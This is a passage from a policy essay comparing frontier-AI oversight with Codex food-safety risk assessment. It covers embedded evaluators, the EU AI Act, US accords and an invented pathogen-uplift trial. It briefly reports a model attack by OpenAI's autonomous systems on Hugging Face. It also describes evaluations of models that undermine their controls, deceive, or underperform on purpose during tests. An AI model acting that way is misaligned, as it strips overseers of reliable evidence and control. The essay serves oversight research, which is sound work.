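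These institutes have weak legal powers, but so does JECFA, which cannot ban anything. The difference is that a rule obliges CCFA to wait for JECFA, and no similar rule obliges anyone to wait for the institutes. A developer can therefore release a model while a government tester is still working on it. International bodies do not fill this gap, because the UN's scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report review evidence about AI in general and do not clear individual models for release.

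### The European Union has the strongest legal powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

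Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This is the nearest thing in AI to the relationship between JECFA and CCFA, because the panel advises and the AI Office, a public authority, decides what to do.

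The match is still loose. The panel does not have to assess a model before release. The AI Office can also run its own evaluation, so the same office may both assess a risk and decide how to respond to it, which Codex rules out.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice choose how much risk is acceptable, but they must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office has a say in whether a company's framework is good enough, a power no American authority has. Anterola and colleagues see the Code as one possible route to an enforceable common minimum.

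### The United States relies on promises and state law

The White House has had a voluntary framework for frontier AI since August 2026. It prefers the industry to police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and "need to come to a consensus on what they want", and that worried companies were free to "throttle their models". In Codex, governments have to reach a consensus on what to allow.

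On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala), but the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

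State law goes further. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's law and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

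Legislators have set part of the standard by deciding what scale of harm counts as a catastrophe. They have not decided how likely such a catastrophe may be before a developer must act, or which test should measure that likelihood. As Anterola and colleagues point out, SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A developer therefore takes much less legal risk by promising a compelling argument than by committing to a precise test, because a court can recognise when it has broken the more precise commitment.

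### Evaluators move inside the companies

Third-party evaluators have tested frontier models for years, usually for a short period before a release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deceiving, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. OpenAI says these tests supplement the ones it runs under its own framework.

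In early 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A model can do damage inside a company before any customer has used it, so a test tied to public release would come too late to prevent that damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Details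 had recently emerged about an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Within a week, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the calls for embedding evaluators, linking to posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They asked every frontier company to take part and set conditions on independence, access, publication and protection from retaliation.

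Two of the developers had announced programmes by December:

- Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.
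- OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

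OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

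#### Who chooses what the evaluators examine

Embedding places more outside assessors inside the developer, but the developer still has a large say over what they examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wants outside assessors to work to. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR has more freedom. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR is to set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, as long as it stays within that run and the agreed access.

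Food assessors do not choose their own subjects either, but governments choose for them. A company that makes aspartame can lobby its national delegation, but it cannot set JECFA's agenda.

### Who can stop a release

In most cases, only the developer can delay a release over safety concerns. Embedded evaluators can complain and can publish their findings, subject to agreed redactions. Transluce can take disputes over its access first to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release over safety concerns. This power is a check on managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

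As Gyges points out, METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, but that conclusion is too quick. JECFA has no authority over food companies, and its findings count because CCFA must base its recommendations on them. METR has no equivalent of CCFA to report to, so no standard-setter had to respond when it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to NPR, the report alarmed other researchers, and some people called for new regulation.

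Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

The US government can sometimes overrule a developer quickly. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the department cited only undefined national security concerns, whereas CCFA has to explain any factor it relies on besides the science.

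Amodei has proposed that qualified third parties carry out mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that a government agency have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator that certifies aircraft. If outside bodies did the testing and the agency made the decisions, the arrangement would also have something in common with Codex.

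### Codex functions and their nearest counterparts in AI

The table shows the situation as of December 2026. "None" means that no AI body has the function, even if a developer or an evaluator does something similar voluntarily.

| Function | In Codex | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to assess | CCFA proposes a priority list and the Commission approves it | Developers, mostly; government testers and evaluators negotiate the scope with them |
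| Setting assumptions in advance | Governments, through risk assessment policy | Developers, in their own frameworks; the EU Code of Practice limits their choices |
| Supplying the evidence | Companies answer a public call for data, and JECFA searches the literature | Developers grant access to models and records; no public call for data |
| Assessing the risk | JECFA | Developers' own staff, government testers and third-party evaluators |
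| Recording disagreement among assessors | JECFA must report minority opinions | None; the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to allow it |
| Giving a common safety figure | JECFA sets an ADI where the evidence allows | None; each developer has its own thresholds |
| Making the decision wait for the assessment | CCFA may not endorse a limit until JECFA has finished | None for independent assessment |
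| Deciding what risk is acceptable | The Commission, for international standards; each government, for its own territory | Developers; California and New York define catastrophic harm but not an acceptable probability |
| Keeping assessors and deciders apart | The rule of functional separation | None; the EU's scientific panel and AI Office come closest |
| Enforcing the decision | National governments | The European Commission; California, for a developer's own framework; occasional US security orders |
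| Giving an international standard legal weight | WTO agreements | None |

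## The case for separating assessors from standard-setters

The argument for separating assessors from standard-setters is short, and it doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest:

1. What a model can do, and what harm could follow, is an empirical question.
2. How much of that harm to accept in return for the benefits is a political question.
3. Anyone who has to answer both will be tempted to bend the empirical answer to suit the political one.
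4. So different people should answer them, and those who decide what to accept should answer to the public.

Existing safety rules show how political the choice of an acceptable risk is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare limits from other industries for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Differences between the activities may explain part of the gap, but no experiment could show which country's limits are right.

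Koessler and colleagues write that a company that sets no risk limit in advance has "strong incentives to argue that risk estimates are acceptable *in hindsight*". Setting the limit beforehand addresses this problem but gives the company a new reason to produce a low estimate. Estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough that a company could often get the number it wants and still look plausible. Someone other than the company therefore has to check the estimate as well as set the limit.

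Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A different assessor could estimate the risk at each stage of a biological attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate.

### The Red Book

The classic statement of the distinction is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Congress had asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, in which critics attacked how federal agencies estimated risks. Congress wanted to know whether to separate the people who assessed risks from those who wrote the regulations, and whether one organisation could do the assessments for every agency.

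The Council's committee wanted to keep economic and political considerations out of the science. In the chapter *Recommendations*, it warned that even the "mere perception" that they had influenced a scientific interpretation can make the assessment lose its credibility and the decision its legitimacy. It therefore recommended that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it.

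The committee thought that assessment could not be free of policy. Scientists often have to infer human risk from incomplete data, for instance by using the effects of high doses to estimate those of low ones. The committee called the choices involved "risk assessment policy", a term Codex also uses, and wanted agencies to settle as many of them as possible in written guidelines.

But the Red Book is a poor authority to cite for creating a separate body, because its committee rejected that idea. The committee compared arrangements at four federal agencies and found no clear evidence that organisational separation reduced political influence on the science. It thought the main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. One proposal it rejected, from an industry group called the American Industrial Health Council, was for a central science panel.

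Instead, the committee asked each agency to write a detailed risk assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and to have independent scientists review it. The reviewers' evaluation would be public but not binding, and the agency would have to respond to any important criticism.

These agencies did not sell the chemicals they assessed, which matters a great deal when applying the Red Book to AI. The committee barred scientists from reviewing a substance in which they or their employers had a substantial economic interest. Under that rule, a developer's staff could not review an assessment of their own company's model. The Red Book therefore strongly supports independent review of AI assessments, but gives little support to creating a new organisation to carry them out.

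The Red Book was influential mostly because of the distinction itself. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, a later National Research Council report described popularising the distinction as the book's main achievement.

### Europe's separate food assessor

The European Union went further after the food scares of the 1990s. The worst was over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. The British government assured the public for years that beef was safe, then acknowledged in 1996 that people had probably caught a form of the disease. In 1999 contaminated animal feed spread dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, through Belgium's food supply.

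According to the University of Reading's account of EU food law, people saw the close link between scientific assessment and political decisions during the BSE crisis as one reason consumers lost confidence. In January 2002, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give scientific advice and "independent information" on food risks. EFSA assesses the risks, and the European Commission, the Parliament and national governments decide what to do about them.

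The EU hoped to prevent a repeat of the BSE crisis, in which the public could not tell scientific advice from political positions. The dioxin case is weaker support for separating assessors from standard-setters. The University of Reading attributes the trouble in Belgium to a slow official response and poor records along the food chain, which separation would not have fixed.

The Americans and Europeans reached different conclusions partly because they were trying to solve different problems. The Red Book committee thought the problem was mainly a lack of data and that reorganisation would be a distraction. The EU had lost the public's trust, and a visibly separate assessor was one way to win it back. Frontier AI has both problems, since data are scarce and the people who interpret them often work for the company that wants to release the model.

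### Who wants outsiders to set AI thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Setting these thresholds involves deciding, for example, how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would have companies start by setting their own risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for now.

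*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) argues that setting risk tolerances "cannot be left to industry actors alone", partly because infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe for a poor one. For harms to society as a whole, it proposes that researchers and civil society evaluate the severity, governments decide what level is acceptable, and developers keep their models below that level.

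Two surveys suggest that many experts agree, at least in part. The larger is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

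| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | +1.08 |
| AI companies should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | +0.79 |
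| State actors should verify this | +0.89 |
| Accredited third parties should verify this | +1.28 |

The experts clearly rejected letting companies set thresholds on their own. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (+1.56, the highest rating in the survey).

However, the experts mildly disagreed with leaving thresholds to governments alone, whereas in Codex only governments vote on the final standard. They preferred panels that would also include companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. Their views support taking the decision away from developers more than giving it to governments.

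Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". They did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and only about 127 people answered the questions on who should set them. Schuett also wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* with two co-authors, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

The other survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked experts to rate 27 safety measures. One was a package in which a regulator or standards body sets red lines and companies prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crosses one. Depending on the type of risk, 51–78% of experts agreed that this package would effectively reduce it. Raman and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as the share of experts who saw a need for third parties to set such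 thresholds.

The experts did not compare these red lines with ones that companies set for themselves, so someone who wanted a firm red line but didn't mind who set it could also have agreed. Uuk and colleagues had told them to make the generous assumptions that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 76 of the 303 people contacted took part, and about six of them worked in industry.

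In the same survey, between 62% and 87% of the experts thought that third-party audits before release would be effective. They were somewhat more confident about independent assessors than about independent standard-setters, although the ranges overlap.

### Assessors with no standard-setter

Two international bodies already assess AI without prescribing policy. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the International AI Safety Report has the backing of 33 governments and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The 2025 report described a dilemma for governments, which may impose needless rules if they act early or leave people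 unprotected if they wait for proof, and it left the choice to them.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members are to write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The same resolution created a separate forum for governments to discuss AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel was due to present its first report in July 2026. This pairing looks a little like JECFA and the Codex Commission, but the Dialogue does not adopt standards.

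The *Singapore Consensus* shows how assessors' work can inform further research. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met and built on the International AI Safety Report to agree on research priorities. They excluded policy research but listed developing red lines and risk thresholds as future work. Researchers can work out how to measure whether a model has crossed a red line, but if the argument for separation is right, they have no special authority to decide where that line should be.

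### A worked case: help with making a pathogen

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model, and early tests suggest it may help a novice make a dangerous virus. Here the standard-setter is a government agency, and the assessor is a panel of nine scientists who work for neither the agency nor the developer.

#### The agency's mandate

The agency discusses a draft with the panel and publishes the final version before testing starts:

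- **Question:** How much does the model raise the chance that someone with basic training in biology can complete the laboratory work, compared with using textbooks and a search engine?
- **Options to compare:** The developer could give every customer full access, or it could use filters that reserve detailed help with virology for vetted laboratories.
- **Method:** Novices work for eight weeks on a harmless virus that stands in for a dangerous one.
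- **Uncertainty:** The panel reports its best estimate and a 95% confidence interval, and any member who disagrees can add a written dissent.
- **Limit:** The agency will permit an option only if the upper end of the interval is below 5 percentage points.

The comparison with a search engine follows a warning from Raman and colleagues that if assessors compared each new model only with existing models, every release could justify another that was slightly more dangerous. They also describe applying a limit to either the average estimate or the upper end of the interval. The agency has chosen the upper end, which is more cautious. The figure of 5 points is a political choice too, and the agency has to defend it in public.

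#### The panel's report

The panel randomly assigns 600 novices to three equal groups:

| Help available | Novices who succeeded | Increase over search engine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and search engine | 8 of 200 (4%) | – | – |
| Model with full access | 14 of 200 (7%) | 3 points | −1.5 to 7.5 points |
| Model with filters | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0 points | −3.8 to 3.8 points |

For full access, the calculation is:

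3 points ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 200) = 3 ± 4.5 points

The panel says it does not know how well these results apply to a dangerous virus, how many people would try to make one, or how often a determined attacker would get past the filters.

One member dissents. She believes the trial exaggerates the risk because the harmless virus is easier to work with than a dangerous one, and that the true upper end for full access is below 5 points. The other eight find this plausible but have no data to calculate a correction.

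#### The agency's decision

The agency refuses full access because the upper end of the interval is 7.5 points. It permits the filtered version, whose upper end is 3.8 points, provided the developer reports every case it finds of someone bypassing the filters.

The agency also responds to the dissenting member. It writes that she may be right, but that it will not rely on a correction nobody has measured when a mistake could kill many people. It will reconsider if a second trial with a more difficult virus supports her view. The agency admits that the filters will frustrate students and small laboratories that cannot easily get vetted, and says it accepts this drawback.

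#### What the separation adds

The interval for full access includes zero, so a developer that both assessed the risk and set the standard could have truthfully reported no statistically significant effect from the same trial and released the model to everyone.

Much of the difference comes from fixing the rule in advance, which a developer could do by itself. But a developer that writes its own rule can choose a convenient one and revise it later. Anthropic, for example, said it would probably revise the wording of its higher biological threshold. A developer can also choose the size of the trial. With only 50 novices in each group and the same success rates, the interval for full access would run from about −6 to 12 points, making it even easier to report no significant effect. Under the agency's rule, a small trial counts against release, so anyone who wants the model released has a reason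 to pay for a large one.

A real panel would probably have weaker evidence than this, because there are no agreed tests for the practical stages of making a biological weapon. It would have to rely more on its members' judgement, so their independence from the developer would matter even more.

### Making sure the assessors answer the right question

The Red Book committee worried that separated assessors would lose touch with the regulators who need their answers. To estimate how many people a hazard will reach, assessors have to know which policies regulators are considering. Regulators need to hear directly from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assessors' assumptions. A panel of virologists left to itself might spend a year testing whether the model beats experts on a virology exam, which would not help the agency choose between full access and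 filters.

Codex answers this objection by having risk managers set the assessors' mandate in advance, after consulting them. *Product, not process!*, an article on biotechnology and food safety, cites this rule to show that the two jobs are not "watertight compartments". In the pathogen case, the agency makes sure that the panel compares the options the agency is considering, and the panel can object before the trial begins if eight weeks is too short to produce informative results.

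This is a good reply where there is a standard-setter to write the mandate. The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent of CCFA to request an assessment of whether a particular model is safe enough to release, so it can be thorough and still not answer the question a regulator would face. A mandate also doesn't make the assessors faster, and the Red Book committee expected a separate organisation to be less responsive to regulators who needed timely reports.

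## The case against separating them

Critics make two arguments against separation. The first is that nobody can separate risk assessment from risk management, because scientists make value judgements throughout an assessment. The second is that governments could separate them but shouldn't, because a body that does both jobs works faster and understands more.

### Value judgements inside the science

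Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, made the first complaint well known in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise American regulators. Unlike academic researchers, who can wait for better data, scientists doing what she called "regulatory science" have to reach a conclusion in time for a decision. In her account, advisers, officials and companies negotiate case by case where science ends and policy begins. Drawing that line is also a political act, because whoever gets a question labelled "scientific" takes it away from politicians and the public.

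The judgements start with the choice of which risks to assess. Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor industrial city of about 40,000 people, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator when a soil decontamination plant was proposed. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), the state's environmental agency planned to estimate how much risk the plant would add. Community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then agreed to assess all the city's pollution together. A new plant can add little risk in a place where the total is already alarming, so the two assessments could support opposite decisions even if both were accurate.

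Scientists also need default assumptions where data are missing. In 1994 the EPA finished a $6 million reassessment of dioxin. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known. Under a different assumption, the same data suggest it could be much less dangerous. The 2,000-page reassessment did not settle which assumption was right.

A less obvious example, from an FAO expert consultation on food safety and ethics, is the choice of denominator when estimating how often genetic modification causes harm. An assessor could count every modification, including the many that never become products, or only those intended as food, although some intended for animal feed will end up in food anyway. The estimate can vary considerably with the choice.

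Risk assessors must also decide how much proof to require. Scientists normally begin from a null hypothesis, which assumes no effect until the data show one. *Understanding Risk* points out that this puts a greater burden of proof on people who want to restrict an activity than on people who want to pursue it. Suppose that, in the invented pathogen trial, full access to the model really raises a novice's chance of success from 4% to 7%. With 200 novices in each group, a conventional significance test would miss the increase about three times in four. A scientist who then reported "no significant effect" would be following normal practice, even though that practice favours release.

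### Food assessors' hidden choices

Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, of the University of Sussex, have made this argument about food. *Science in Trade Disputes Related to Potential Risks*, which they wrote with colleagues, compares cases in which governments disagreed about whether a product was safe. Hartley (2014) reports Millstone's argument that different assumptions can explain the conflicts over beef hormones, genetically modified maize and a hormone that raises cows' milk yield. These assumptions had often stayed "implicit, unacknowledged and unexamined", so each side could believe that its own position was based on science and the other's on politics.

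Millstone (2026, *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?*) counted the toxicity studies of aspartame that EFSA, the EU's food assessor, treated as reliable in 2013. EFSA treated as reliable 62 of the 81 studies that did not indicate possible harm and none of the 73 that did.

The count does not prove that EFSA was wrong. The studies that reported harm may have been weaker, as JECFA thought the Soffritti studies were, and another reader might sort the 154 studies differently. But a result as extreme as 0 out of 73 means EFSA should be able to show that it judged both groups by the same criteria. Millstone thinks EFSA gave the benefit of the doubt to the product. If he is right, EFSA presented a choice about how cautious to be as a finding about the quality of experiments.

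### The National Research Council changes its emphasis

The National Research Council, whose Red Book had popularised the distinction between assessment and management, later moved closer to the critics' position. Its *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) added a second approach that was "less linear and more interactive". Two years later, *Understanding Risk* blamed "too strict a separation" for an unworkably narrow view of what a risk summary should contain.

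One of its examples is the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US government spent billions of dollars studying the risks of underground disposal, largely whether waste would leak. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century. Many opponents wanted to know whether anyone needed a permanent repository yet and why it should go in a state with no nuclear power plants, and better studies of leakage could not answer those questions.

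The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) proposed a procedure for the EPA based on this lesson. Officials, assessors and the people affected would first list the options, including doing nothing, then plan an assessment that could distinguish between them. Before anyone made a decision, they would check whether the assessment had distinguished between the options. The Council's committee called it a misinterpretation of the Red Book to think that assessors "should be shielded" from the decision their work was meant to support.

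These books are weaker evidence against separation than they may seem. *Understanding Risk* still describes the distinction as useful for protecting scientists from political pressure. *Science and Decisions* also keeps it, and says that risk managers' preferences must not influence how assessors do their work. Both books call for much more conversation between assessors and managers, especially at the start, but neither would let a manager change a result.

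### The same judgements in a test of an AI model

Tests of AI models contain at least as many of these choices. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a model's failure on a set of tests is good evidence that the model is safe:

- The testers have thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the practice task would also fail at the real, dangerous one.
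- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation.

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw. It first succeeded in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The model is now old, but testers still face this problem. Only a success settles whether a model can do something, since a failure may just mean that the testers gave up too soon.

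There is no general scientific rule for when testers should stop looking for a dangerous ability. The decision depends on how bad it would be to miss one and how much time and money anyone is willing to spend on the search.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart suggest as a standard that testers should be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. That is feasible if the attackers are amateurs but much harder if they work for a hostile government, so someone has to choose which attackers to plan for. Choosing to plan only for amateurs leaves the public exposed to more capable attackers. In Codex terms, that choice is risk management, even if it appears in the methods section of a technical report.

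To assess a model that acts on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, because there is no attacker whose results they could aim to beat instead. The model might also underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to justify assuming that testers have reached the model's limit.

They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and they want development to stop if the justification is inadequate. This reverses the burden of proof in the null hypothesis, since the developer has to show that its evidence of safety is good enough. They also think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule could stop a great deal of work. That choice is defensible, but it too is a value judgement, and the people who run the tests have no special authority to make it.

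### How far Codex's reply goes

Codex concedes most of this. The FAO consultation wrote that a scientific risk assessment "requires a host of value judgements", and risk assessment policy is meant to give governments control of those judgements before the assessment begins. Millstone (2020) credits the Codex Commission with recognising and naming these assumptions. He thinks its members implicitly rejected the view that policy simply follows from science. Millstone, one of the most persistent critics of food assessors, therefore objects much less to the Codex rule than to governments that ignore it.

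People who worry about regulators' use of science for other reasons also support this reply. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, argues that decision-makers cannot get the policy they intend unless they can see where the science ends and the value judgements begin. On this view, the difficulty of drawing the line is a reason to work harder at marking it. *Risk-assessment policies*, a study of Codex and five countries, found that assessors inevitably had a risk-assessment policy and could choose only whether it was open or hidden.

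In practice, governments often leave risk assessment policy hidden. Millstone says that policy-makers "very rarely" set these assumptions explicitly and accountably, and that scientists often decide them instead. He singles out the European Commission and the governments of EU countries, the United States and Britain. According to Hartley, EFSA plays a significant part in setting its own risk assessment policy through the guidance it writes. Codex is also inconsistent, since JECFA still relies on its own conventions for additives.

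Merging the two jobs would not necessarily fix this. The EPA both assesses and regulates risks, yet *Science and Decisions* found that agency staff routinely used several default assumptions that appeared nowhere in the EPA's guidelines.

A harder problem is that managers cannot give instructions about a choice nobody has noticed yet. The FAO consultation admits that some ambiguities become apparent only once assessors reach fairly technical decisions. Suppose an agency tells AI testers to plan for a criminal group with $100,000 and three months, and to keep improving the supporting software until two weeks of work bring no further gain. Those instructions would settle a good deal about elicitation, but not what the testers should do if, in the second month, they began to suspect that the model was failing on purpose. They would have to go back to the agency, or report one result that treats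 the failures as genuine and another that does not.

Scientists will still have to make some judgements themselves, whatever instructions anyone writes in advance. A government can tell assessors to apply the same quality criteria to every study, perhaps before looking at the results, but it can't sensibly tell them whether a particular study in rats meets those criteria.

The Codex rule also gives politicians a new way to influence the outcome. An agency that wanted GPT-4 Turbo on the market could have told testers to assume an attacker who has basic software and gives up quickly, and it would have got a figure close to 5% rather than 100%. The agency would have to publish this instruction before it knew the result, and rival experts could criticize it. These safeguards help, but they are incomplete because an experienced official can often guess which assumption will produce the convenient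 answer.

The first complaint is therefore a stronger objection to careless descriptions of Codex than to the arrangement itself. The Codex rule doesn't cleanly separate facts from values, and nobody should claim that it does. But it can make a named public body answer for the largest value judgements, provided that the body writes them down and stays available for questions during the assessment. Otherwise, scientists will make political choices without answering to the public for them, as Millstone describes.

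### Keeping both jobs in the same hands

People who make the second complaint can accept all of that and still see no point in separation. Every handover takes time and loses information. The person who knows why a test gave an odd result may also be the best person to say what should be done about it, and a written report conveys only part of what that person knows. The delay matters more in AI than in food, because a developer may have replaced a model before two committees have finished their work on it.

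The complaint comes in several versions, depending on whom one would trust with both jobs.

#### A single public regulator

American drug approval is the usual model for keeping risk assessment and decision-making together. A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's own doctors, statisticians and toxicologists review them, and the same agency decides whether to approve the drug. This fits a wider North American view of risk. According to barfblog (2014), a food-safety blog, people in the United States and Canada see assessment, management and communication as interdependent, while Europeans treat the separation of roles as fundamental.

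The main advantage of a single regulator is that its decision-makers would know more. In the pathogen case, the deciding official could have asked the dissenting scientist the same day how much easier the harmless virus was to work with. The agency could have ordered a second trial without negotiating a new mandate with a separate panel. Its staff would also see the results of each decision and could use them in the next one. If something went wrong, the public would know which body was responsible.

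Keeping both jobs in one agency leaves a conflict of interest inside it. The director who faces pressure to approve a model also supervises the people who write the assessment. If a minister strongly wants the model released, the director can ask the staff to reconsider the 7.5 points, and the staff know that the director decides their promotions. An agency that has approved a product also has a reason to be reluctant to find it dangerous. The Red Book's remedies, a written assessment before the decision and review by outside scientists, would help more with the pressure on staff than with this reluctance.

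Another remedy is for the legislature to make the main value judgement first. According to *Understanding Risk*, the US Congress did this before the 1970s by deciding which harms should trigger action. Agencies such as the FDA then mostly had to determine facts, for instance whether a chemical caused cancer, and their decisions were supposed to follow more or less automatically. One agency could both assess risks and set standards because elected politicians had already made much of the value judgement. An AI regulator would lack that advantage, since even California and New York have not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

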